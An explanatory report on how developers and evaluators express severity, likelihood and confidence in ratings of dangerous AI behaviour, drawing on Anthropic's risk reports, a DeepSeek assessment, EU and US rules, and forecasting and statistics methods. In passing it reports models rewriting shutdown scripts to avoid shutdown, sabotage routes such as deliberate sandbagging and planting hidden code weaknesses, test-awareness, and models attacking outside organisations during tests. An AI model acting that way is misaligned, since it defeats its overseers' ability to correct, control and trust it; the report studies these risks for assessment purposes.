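# Communicating uncertainty in severity ratings of dangerous AI behaviours

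## What a severity rating is and who relies on it

A severity rating is a short published judgement of how dangerous an AI model is in some respect, such as whether it might sabotage the company running it or help somebody build a weapon. AI developers and outside organisations that test models write these ratings. The word "severity" is a little imprecise, because most ratings also consider how likely the harm is.

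Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in February of that year, is a typical case. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and the report covers four ways in which they might contribute to a catastrophe. The summary table near the front closes with a row of overall verdicts. In shortened form:

| Threat | What Anthropic means by it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes sabotage | A model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, which raises the risk of a later catastrophe | "Very low but not negligible" |
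| Automated research and development | Models speed up technical research so much that the balance of power shifts, or that AI systems with dangerous goals can do far more harm | "Very low" |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals or small groups with limited resources get hold of such weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Better-resourced groups create weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

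Readers can test some of the claims higher up in the same table. For example, Anthropic states that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, had high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge, and anyone with access to the model can check this. The verdicts are harder to check because the table gives no number or time period for them and names no event that would count against them. A year without a catastrophe would fit both "very low" and "moderate". A catastrophe would not settle the matter either, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

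The ranking is only partly clear too. Presumably "very low" is below "very low but not negligible", and both are below "low", but the gap between them could be a factor of two or a thousand. "Substantial uncertainty" could mean that the true risk may be well above low, or just that Anthropic has little evidence either way. Yet the wording matters because, directly under the table, Anthropic describes the risks as low for all four threats and, with that in mind, judges that its development and deployment of AI pass "a societal cost-benefit test".

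### Severity, likelihood, risk and confidence

Four terms help to analyse such a verdict. *Severity* is how bad the outcome would be if the behaviour occurred and had its effect. *Likelihood* is the probability of a defined event within a stated period or number of uses. A *risk rating* is a published grade, such as "low", that combines severity and likelihood. All four of Anthropic's verdicts are risk ratings. *Confidence* is how well founded a judgment of severity or likelihood is, and how much new evidence could change it.

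Keeping severity and likelihood apart takes some care, as Anthropic's treatment of sabotage shows. Sabotage in Anthropic's sense makes a later catastrophe more likely rather than killing anyone directly, and Anthropic prioritises the kinds that could raise the probability of one by, say, half or more. To use an invented figure, if the chance of such a catastrophe over some period is 2%, successful sabotage raises it to 3%. The added expected harm is 1% of the harm a catastrophe would do, which is half the expected harm without sabotage. Anthropic does the same calculation in a footnote, without the invented figure. The severity of sabotage therefore already includes a probability, separate from the likelihood that a model attempts sabotage and succeeds. Anthropic's fuller wording covers every step from the model's actions to the catastrophe. It rates as "very low" the risk of catastrophic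 outcomes substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions, meaning actions against its developers' intentions.

Confidence is the term that writers most easily mix up with likelihood. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the sabotage risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, in almost the same words as the later report. They added that they were "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. A reader can take this as a probability, perhaps 70% or 80%, that no such goals exist, or as a remark that the evidence is decent but not strong. Only the second is confidence as defined here. A grade on its own doesn't separate the two. When Anthropic raised its rating for AI tampering with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, as SC Media reported in *Anthropic details new AI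 model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the change of word alone could have reflected a new view of severity, of likelihood or of the evidence.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Ratings also differ in whether they cover a capability or a propensity. A *capability* is something a model can do when a tester pushes it to do its best, and a *propensity* is something it tends to do without being pushed.

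Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports both capability and propensity results for a single model. DeepSeek, the model's developer, commissioned the tests from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. The capability tests showed that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. The propensity tests showed that it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant test cases when it ran without guardrails, and in 12% with them. A rating of the danger from "loss of control" has to draw on both findings, although the limited capability lowers the danger and the tendency to resist shutdown raises it. Concordia AI similarly says of misuse that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities can still be risky to deploy if its safeguards fail easily.

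A finding that a model can't do something holds until a more capable version arrives or somebody finds a better way to draw the capability out, while a finding that it doesn't tend to do something holds only if the model behaves the same way outside tests. In its shutdown tests, Concordia AI often saw signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and advises care with those results. The true rates could be higher or lower than 40% and 12%.

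Anthropic's February report shows how much a single verdict can depend on a model's propensity for sabotage. The report divides sabotage into eight pathways. In one, which Anthropic calls diffuse sandbagging, a model deliberately does poor work across a great many safety research tasks. Each act is easy, so a lack of skill offers little protection, but the model would have to repeat the act very often without being noticed. Anthropic counts the model's lack of propensity as a strong mitigating factor for this pathway and monitoring as a weak one. Another pathway is planting hidden weaknesses in code for later models to exploit. This takes few acts, but they are difficult, and Anthropic counts lack of propensity, monitoring and ordinary security defences as moderate mitigating factors. The overall verdict, "very low but not negligible", covers both pathways, although the evidence behind them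 is quite different.

### Uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from ignorance

Some uncertainty comes from chance. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same model with the same instructions can behave well in one run and badly in the next. Even if testers knew for certain that a model rewrites its shutdown script in 12% of runs, they could not predict whether it would do so in the next run, and more testing would not help.

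Other uncertainty comes from ignorance. For example, a model either does or doesn't behave well only because it recognises a test. Assessors who don't know which is true may give a probability, but better evidence could push it towards 0 or 1.

A bare percentage can express either chance or ignorance, and the consequences differ a lot when a developer runs many copies of one model. Suppose there are 1,000 deployments, each with a 1% probability of a serious incident. If the 1% is pure chance and the deployments are independent, the developer should expect about ten incidents, and the probability of having none is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the 1% is instead the probability that the model has a hidden flaw that causes a serious incident in every deployment, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% probability of no incidents and a 1% probability of 1,000.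 Anthropic's phrase "substantial uncertainty", in its verdict on new types of weapon, seems to reflect mostly ignorance, since Anthropic calls the threat "inherently uncertain" and nobody has a series of past cases to count.

### How to score a probability

When assessors state probabilities for defined events, other people can later score them. *Calibration* is the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the events that an assessor puts at 20%, about a fifth should occur. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

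Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. In a hypothetical example, three assessors each judge ten new models for the risk that outside researchers will publish a way around the safeguards within six months of release. This happens to two of the ten.

| Assessor | Stated probabilities | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
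| A | 20% for all ten models | Perfect | None | 0.16 |
| B | 90% for the two whose safeguards failed, 40% for the other eight | Poor | Perfect | 0.13 |
| C | 50% for four models, including the two that failed, and 0% for the other six | Perfect | Good | 0.10 |

For assessor A, each of the two failures adds (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and each of the eight other models adds 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 1.60, or 0.16 per model. A is perfectly calibrated, but A's figures don't help anyone choose which model needs more work. Assessor B correctly identifies the two models that failed but overstates the danger from the other eight.

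Scores like these work badly for very rare events. If the correct probability is 0.1% and an assessor says 1%, the event will almost certainly not happen, and the squared error will then be 0.0001 instead of 0.000001. Both numbers are so small that the tenfold error barely affects the average. Nobody can score a rating of "very low but not negligible" at all until the assessor specifies an event and a probability.

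### Who writes ratings and what readers decide with them

Developers rate their own models. Anthropic does so under its Responsible Scaling Policy (first version 2023), which it describes as a voluntary framework, and it expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. Outside evaluators also write ratings or review the developer's, on terms that vary. DeepSeek could not revise or veto Concordia AI's findings, but Anthropic could veto publication of a review by three staff of the evaluation nonprofit METR (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Government institutes such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also test models. That institute has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced AI note in a statement published with the Future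 of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, so its findings can inform a decision but not compel one.

The first readers of a severity rating are usually the developer's own executives, who decide whether to release a model, hold it back or stop, and which safeguards to put around it. In February 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.6 under its stricter protections, which included real-time filters against weapons questions. It left the older Claude Sonnet 4, which was noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry, under lighter ones. Executives can also revisit these decisions after release. Anthropic writes that a handful of clear, detected sabotage attempts could lead it to remove a model from key deployments, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely.

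Reviewers read a rating to judge whether the evidence supports it, and they sometimes see material left out of the published version. Regulators want to know whether the developer has met its duties. Customers and the wider public have to decide how far to trust the model and the company, but they have the least evidence and may see little more than the wording of the rating.

### What the law requires

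The most detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

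Signatories must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk. The format is largely up to them. A probability distribution is acceptable, and so is a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a single word such as "moderate". The rule on estimates, Measure 3.4, does not ask for a statement of confidence to go with the word. Uncertainty comes in elsewhere:

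- When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that takes account of uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment itself and the safeguards (Measure 4.1). They may go ahead with a model only if they find the risks acceptable (Measure 4.2).
- They must report the details of that margin to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2).
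- They must explain uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems (Measure 7.3).
- They must estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, and give the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate (Measure 1.1).

The Code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one thing the margin should allow for. This is sensible, but a developer whose past assessments were all phrases like "very low" has no accuracy record to consult. Signatories must define their risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and may add propensities, meaning what models tend to do. Most of the detail goes to the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary need only describe the results at a high level.

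The two American state laws require less. California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share a definition of catastrophic risk and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, require identical transparency reports. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under both laws, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish, with each new frontier model, summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. About every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models.

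Neither law's section on these public reports requires a probability, a level of confidence or any account of uncertainty. According to an analysis written for a California Assembly committee, the Californian bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The definition the two laws share sets a numerical threshold for severity, at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material".

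Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. In New York the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The exception protects a reasonable estimate even if it turns out wrong, and a developer that has written down its evidence and doubts can more easily show that its estimate was reasonable. This weakens the case for vague wording, which a cautious lawyer might prefer because "very low" is much harder to prove false than "below 1 in 1,000 per year".

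## Separating severity, likelihood and confidence

News outlets gave two explanations for Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was responding to recent cybersecurity incidents in which Claude models attacked outside organisations during tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's statement that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and attributes the change to uncertainty rather than new evidence.

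Both accounts can be right. The incidents may have given Anthropic less reason to trust its arguments without refuting them. Its confidence in them would then have fallen, and the expected harm would have risen.

### How Anthropic reached "low"

Anthropic rests the August rating on eight numbered claims. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through them one by one. Risk here means the total expected catastrophic harm that misaligned computations cause and that nobody prevents. Anthropic sorts the harm by the type of misalignment behind it, and breaks each part into factors:

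risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it probably exists. It is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so that testers would probably come across it, and "context-dependent" if it appears so narrowly that they could miss it.

| Type of misalignment | Does it occur? | How harmful is it? | Is the harm mitigated? |
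|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, testers have seen examples | Expected harm is "low" (Claim 2) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" (Claim 3) | No separate rating | "Somewhat likely" (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Claim 4 takes occurrence and harm together | Expected harm is "low", with less confidence than Claim 3 | "Likely" (Claim 5) |

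The probability of occurrence is part of likelihood, and the expected harm is severity. The unmitigated share can belong to either, because stopping a sabotage attempt makes the bad outcome less likely, while repairing the damage quickly makes it less severe.

None of the eight claims includes a number, and the definitions thezvi discusses concern kinds of misalignment, not degrees of probability. Anthropic had described likelihood in much the same way in February. It considered serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and humans closely reviewed what they did, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Those descriptions show what the likelihood depends on, but they don't give a probability for "very low" or "low".

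Anthropic concludes from its claims that the risk through the covered routes is very low. It rates the risk "low" instead because uncertainty has increased, citing what thezvi reports as "an abundance of caution". thezvi agrees with the rating and would choose "low" even after accepting every claim, because the whole model of the problem could be wrong.

thezvi also points out a simpler route to the same verdict. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor planted in training, is "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if "low" means the same thing in Claim 8 as in the verdict, the verdict had to be at least "low" however sure Anthropic was about everything else.

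### Whether doubt should raise a rating

thezvi reports that, by Anthropic's own account, many of the claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Because so many claims share this premise, an error in it would raise several of the factors at once.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose Anthropic gives 90% weight to the view that its claims hold, in which case the annual probability of a catastrophe by this route is 0.01%. It gives the other 10% to the view that Claim 1 is false, in which case the annual probability is 5%. The median is then 0.01%, because most of the weight is there. The mean is:

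0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.009% + 0.5% ≈ 0.51%

The mean is therefore about 51 times the median. If Anthropic had put only 1% weight on the bad case before the incidents, the mean would have been about 0.06%. The incidents would then have raised the mean more than eightfold without changing the median. Under these figures, Anthropic could truthfully write both that its arguments still supported "very low" and that the rating should go up.

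The mean is the right figure for a decision that weighs expected harm, assuming the catastrophe would be equally bad in both cases. The August move is therefore sound in principle, but it is odd to call it caution. If the doubt makes the expected harm larger, the higher rating is just the best estimate and includes no safety margin. A company that signed the EU's Code of Practice would still have to add its margin to that rating.

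Doubt can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. If the starting estimate is 5%, and the assessors come to think there is an even chance that the true figure is 0.01%, the mean falls to about 2.5%. Very small estimates, however, have far more room to rise than to fall. Assessors may also count the same doubt twice. The phrase "very unlikely" in Claim 3, for example, presumably already allows for some chance that the evidence is misleading, so an assessor who raises the final grade "for uncertainty" needs to explain which doubts the claims had left out.

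Confidence still matters once the mean is known, because it affects what to do next. If another developer faced the same 0.51% annual probability, but from a well-measured accident rate, it would need better safeguards and would learn little from studying the rate further. In the 90/10 case, Anthropic could learn a great deal by finding out whether Claim 1 is true. Anthropic would learn much less by waiting, because if the annual probabilities stay fixed, ten years without a catastrophe would reduce the weight on the bad case only from 10% to about 6%.

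The two reports differ in more than their uncertainty. In February Anthropic concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, whereas the August rating covers two more capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". Anthropic also changed its description of the threat from raising the risk of "catastrophic" later outcomes to raising the risk of "significantly harmful" ones, although the formal argument still covers only catastrophic harm. The incidents may also have affected the unmitigated share directly. According to thezvi, models in one evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The late discovery is evidence about how well Anthropic's monitoring works, so it bears on likelihood as well as confidence.

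The grade had already failed to track the risk once that year. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic thus kept the grade in April although it thought the risk had risen, then changed it in August although it thought its arguments still supported the old grade. A plot of the grades over time would show no change in April and a jump in August.

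### Ratings that describe a precaution

Developers sometimes write that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, or treat a model as if it had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed its stricter weapons protections, but applied them because it could no longer clearly rule out the need. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

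Both companies were announcing a decision, which is compatible with almost any probability that the capability is present. Suppose the safeguards impose a loss of 1 unit, but prevent an expected loss of 50 units if the capability is present. They are worth adding whenever the probability of the capability is above 1/50, or 2%, so a developer that adds them might think the probability is 3% or 90%. Readers will therefore often be wrong if they take "treated as High" to mean "probably High" or dismiss it as mere caution.

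"Cannot rule out" is an even weaker claim. It is true of almost any capability that testers have not studied thoroughly, and it can stay true while the probability that the model has the capability rises from 1% to 60%. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by publishing its estimate next to the probability at which it acts, for example "we put the probability at about 10%, and we apply these safeguards above 2%".

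A threshold can make a small disagreement about likelihood look large, because an estimate of 40% becomes "not met" and one of 60% becomes "met". Anthropic's August judgement on automated research may be an example. Its threshold is met when the pace of progress has doubled compared with the rate before AI sped it up. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the threshold unmet but was "less confident" than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. The two organisations could hold these views and still have quite similar probabilities in mind.

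Developers can also change thresholds. Anthropic reworded this one and the one for new biological and chemical weapons between the February and August reports. thezvi expects developers to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it is obviously risky, and to rewrite the threshold when a crossing seems harmless. thezvi accepts that good evidence can justify a more lenient rule, but wants a much higher bar for changing one, especially while a decision that depends on it is pending. "Not met" in two successive reports may therefore refer to different versions of a threshold.

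### Putting likelihood and confidence on separate scales

Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and medical researchers have all faced the problem of firmly worded judgements with a weak basis. The solutions used here come from those fields and were not designed for AI ratings.

The strictest rule for separating likelihood from confidence is in *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015), usually called ICD 203, which sets the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's standards for intelligence analysis. Analysts must not state a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. They must also explain where the uncertainty comes from, such as gaps in their knowledge or the age and amount of their information. Claim 4 in Anthropic's August report combines likelihood and confidence in "low, with less confidence than Claim 3", so it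 would need splitting under this rule. An analyst might write: "Catastrophic harm by this route is very unlikely in the next year. We have low confidence in this judgement, because we would probably not notice misbehaviour that appears only in rare situations."

This stops a reader from taking "low confidence" to mean "low probability", but the reader still may not know how to combine the two sentences. In the 90/10 example, an analyst could base "very unlikely" on the median of 0.01% and use "low confidence" to warn of the 5% case, or could already have included that case in a mean of 0.51%. A decision-maker who guesses wrong about which the analyst meant will misjudge the probability by a factor of about 50.

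The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, rates confidence and likelihood on separate formal scales. Mastrandrea, Field, Stocker and colleagues (2010) set out both scales in a guidance note for its fifth assessment. Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Likelihood has its own set of words, each with a numerical range. IPCC authors normally use the likelihood words only for findings in which they have high or very high confidence.

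A likelihood is harder to interpret when it is given with less than high confidence. In its 2013 report on the physical science of climate change, the IPCC judged it "very unlikely", with medium confidence, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by more than 6°C. Many AI ratings also combine a bad outcome, a small probability and a less than solid basis. "Very unlikely" on the IPCC scale means a probability of at most 10%, but it is hard to tell whether medium confidence means that this limit already allows for all the doubts, or that the true probability could well be higher.

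Margherita Harris (2021), a philosopher of science, makes a general objection of this kind in the doctoral thesis *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*. Harris argues that the IPCC's guidance leaves both "confidence" and "likelihood" persistently ambiguous, and that no sound interpretation of the two terms fits everything it recommends. A separate confidence level can't change a likelihood that already accounts for all the evidence and all the doubts about it. If the likelihood accounts for only some of the doubts, readers need a way to add the rest, and the IPCC doesn't give them one.

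This is a serious objection to using two words and leaving readers to combine them. It is less damaging if likelihood is always the assessor's all-things-considered probability and confidence describes only how far new evidence could move it. The 0.51% then goes into the decision about release, and the low confidence is a reason to spend money on finding out whether Claim 1 is true and to revisit the decision soon.

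Medical reviewers who use GRADE, a system that Guyatt, Oxman, Vist and colleagues (2008) described in the *BMJ*, estimate how much a treatment helps and then grade the quality of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start as high and observational studies as low. Reviewers lower the grade for bias in how researchers ran the studies, conflicting results, imprecise figures, missing publications, or evidence that only indirectly addresses the question. The grade indicates how likely further research is to change the estimate, which is close to what this report means by confidence.

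Several of these faults have counterparts in AI testing. Tests that a model recognises as tests give only indirect evidence of how it behaves in use, so Concordia AI's shutdown results for DeepSeek would be rated one grade lower for this reason. A developer that publishes only some of its evaluations creates a problem similar to publication bias. METR (2026) similarly distinguished a conclusion from its support when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the "very low" rating for automated research.

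GRADE was built for questions that researchers can answer with trials. Nobody can run a randomised trial of AI catastrophes, so the evidence for nearly every verdict on catastrophic risk would be rated "very low". Those ratings might be fair, but they would not help readers tell the better-supported verdicts from the worse ones. GRADE probably suits the separate claims in a risk report better than the final verdict.

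### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two figures instead of a probability and a confidence word. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a proposition, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between the two figures represents ignorance.

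In Lohn's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

- One side out of six definitely has a star, so the belief is 1/6, or about 17%.
- Two sides definitely don't, so the plausibility is 1 − 2/6 = 4/6, or about 67%.
- The other three sides are unknown, so the ignorance is 3/6, or 50%.

Lohn writes this as a triplet: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die it is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a single probability, you have to assume something about the unseen sides. If they have stars as often as the sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3. If each unseen side is equally likely to be starred or blank, it is 1/6 + 1/2 × 3/6 = 5/12, or about 42%. You can't tell from the sides you have seen which assumption is better.

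The same thing happens in reverse when an expert gives only a probability. Lohn uses the example of a "concerned" group of experts who put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%. That figure fits the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], from someone who claims no ignorance. It also fits [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from someone who has almost no evidence either way but thinks what little there is favours survival by three to one. The plausibility of extinction is 25% for the first person and 99.7% for the second. Lohn points out that these are very different things to tell a policymaker.

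Anthropic's February verdict on new types of weapon, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", would be much clearer in this form. In two invented examples, [0.01, 0.29, 0.70] would mean that Anthropic has very little evidence of danger and not much evidence of safety, while [0.01, 0.94, 0.05] would mean that it has searched thoroughly and found little evidence of danger. The scheme can also express "cannot rule out" as a claim that the plausibility is not close to zero.

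The triplet can also represent distrust of an assessor. Lohn multiplies an expert's certainties by the expert's reliability and assigns the remainder to ignorance. If a developer's figures are [0.2, 0.8, 0] and a reader considers the developer 30% reliable, the reader's own triplet is [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The plausibility of the bad outcome rises from 20% to 76%, though the reader has no new evidence of danger. Somebody has to choose the 30%, and that figure is as much of a guess as the probability it replaces.

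A larger problem is that many decisions require a single number. Suppose a star would cost you $60 and you can insure against it for $20. The expected loss is $10 if you use the belief of 1/6, so the insurance isn't worth buying, but $40 if you use the plausibility of 4/6, so it is. You would be indifferent at a probability of 1/3. Belief and plausibility show that the decision depends on the unseen sides, but not whether to buy the insurance. Lohn also warns that the two figures are not always lower and upper limits for a probability, because combining conflicting sources can invalidate that interpretation.

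Assessors could adopt the most useful part of the proposal without the mathematics. Lohn suggests that anyone discussing an AI risk also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A "low" rating means something quite different when there is little evidence either way than when there is strong evidence that the risk won't materialise.

### Why risk matrices lose information

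Many organisations combine severity and likelihood in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Each cell has a grade, often with a traffic-light colour. The EU's Code of Practice allows estimates in this form.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Louis Anthony Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Such a matrix can also put very different risks in the same cell, or give the smaller of two risks the higher grade.

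A hypothetical matrix shows both faults. In it, an annual probability below 1% is "unlikely" and one from 1% to 10% is "possible". An incident that kills between 1,000 and 100,000 people is "severe". A severe threat is rated medium if it is unlikely and high if it is possible.

| Threat | Annual probability | Deaths if it happens | Grade | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | 90,000 | Medium | 810 |
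| B | 9% | 1,100 | High | 99 |
| C | 0.0001% | 1,100 | Medium | 0.0011 |

Threat B gets the highest grade, although A has about eight times as many expected deaths. A and C get the same grade, although their expected deaths differ by a factor of more than 700,000. Narrower bands would help, but any band wide enough to be convenient will hide some differences.

Cox found that risk matrices do worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe outcomes are rarer. For some sets of risks like this, using a matrix leads to worse decisions than choosing at random. This is a concern when rating AI systems, because minor misbehaviour is common and the catastrophes in developers' reports are supposed to be very rare.

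Matrices also don't show confidence. The threat in the 90/10 example has an annual probability of either 0.01% or 5%, so it belongs partly in "unlikely" and partly in "possible". Using the mean of 0.51% would put it in "unlikely", and the matrix would not show that a single discovery could move it to "possible".

Risk matrices are not always better than plain text at conveying information about risks, although they are usually defended as easy to understand. Sutherland, Recchia, Dryhurst and Freeman (2022) found this in two online experiments with 2,699 people in all, though the experiments did not involve AI ratings. When each step on a matrix's scale was a multiple of the last, as with 1, 10 and 100, people understood the matrix better if its labels made this clear. Better design did not change which risks people chose to reduce, and they still preferred reducing a risk's impact to reducing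 its likelihood.

The colours in a risk matrix can also distort choices. Proto, Recchia, Dryhurst and Freeman (2023) found preliminary evidence that people value a reduction in risk more if it moves the risk across a colour boundary. The effect seemed to be stronger in people who were good with numbers, or limited to them, so expertise may not protect against it. A developer's executives could make the same mistake if they favour a safeguard that moves a risk from red to amber over one that prevents more harm but leaves the risk in red.

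A matrix may still be good enough for separating obviously trivial risks from obviously serious ones. When the difference is less clear, assessors can keep the layout and print the estimated probability and harm in each cell, which preserves information that is lost when the cell shows only a colour.

### Anchoring severity

All these methods need severity levels that mean the same thing to everyone. In February, Anthropic used several kinds of reference point. For new types of weapon, it compared the possible damage with that of COVID-19. For catastrophic risk in general, it referred to "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" and chose not to adopt the thresholds in any particular law. For sabotage, it used a proportional increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a catastrophe.

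The proportion lets Anthropic compare sabotage with disasters that kill people directly, but it depends on a baseline that Anthropic's footnote doesn't give. A 50% increase adds 0.05 percentage points if the chance of catastrophe over some period is 0.1%, but 5 points if it is 10%, which makes the sabotage 100 times as severe. Two assessors could both write "a 50% increase" without noticing that they disagree about the baseline.

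If the baseline is 2% and a model has a 1% chance of carrying out this kind of sabotage successfully, the model adds 0.01 × 0.5 × 2% = 0.01 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. An assessor can vary each figure separately to see which one affects the result most, and can tell whether a disagreement is about likelihood (the 1%) or severity (the 50%).

The assessor also has to decide whose risk the figure measures. Anthropic distinguishes between "marginal" risk, which its systems add to the risks from other developers' systems, and "absolute" risk, which would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. The same model could easily have a low marginal risk and a high absolute risk.

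Nobody can observe a 50% increase in the probability of a catastrophe, so nobody could check whether a model had caused such an increase. An assessor can instead tie the severity level to an observable event earlier in the causal chain, such as a model disabling a safety monitor on production systems and staff taking more than a week to notice. The assessor would give a probability for that event and a separate estimate of how much it would raise the risk of catastrophe. Outsiders could later score the probability, but the second estimate would remain a matter of judgement.

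## What test results and graders can support

An assessor estimating the probability of an observable event, such as a model disabling a safety monitor, usually starts from test results. Testers have often run hundreds of tests for the most serious behaviours without observing them, but this is weaker evidence of a low probability than it sounds.

### A behaviour that never appears in testing

Suppose testers run a model 300 times and never see the behaviour. If the model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. By convention, assessors look for the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

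(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 1%, so a million uses could still produce about 10,000 cases. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives approximately this limit. Doctors use this "rule of three" for complications that have not yet occurred, and engineers have the same problem with parts that have never failed, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

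The 95% means that if the true rate were above 1%, tests like these would have less than a 5% chance of finding no cases. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand. It also doesn't measure how well founded the judgement is, because the calculation assumes that the runs were independent, that the grader caught every case and that the tests resembled real use.

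The limit also falls slowly. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that testers need 299 clean independent runs to lower the limit to 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and nearly 30,000 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. People send language models billions of queries a day (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026), so even a rate of 0.01% could mean many incidents.

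Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change somebody's mind. A clean test can be good evidence against a common fault but almost worthless against a rare one. Suppose you think a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean runs, the probability of the higher rate should drop to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 520 clean runs lower it only to about 44%.

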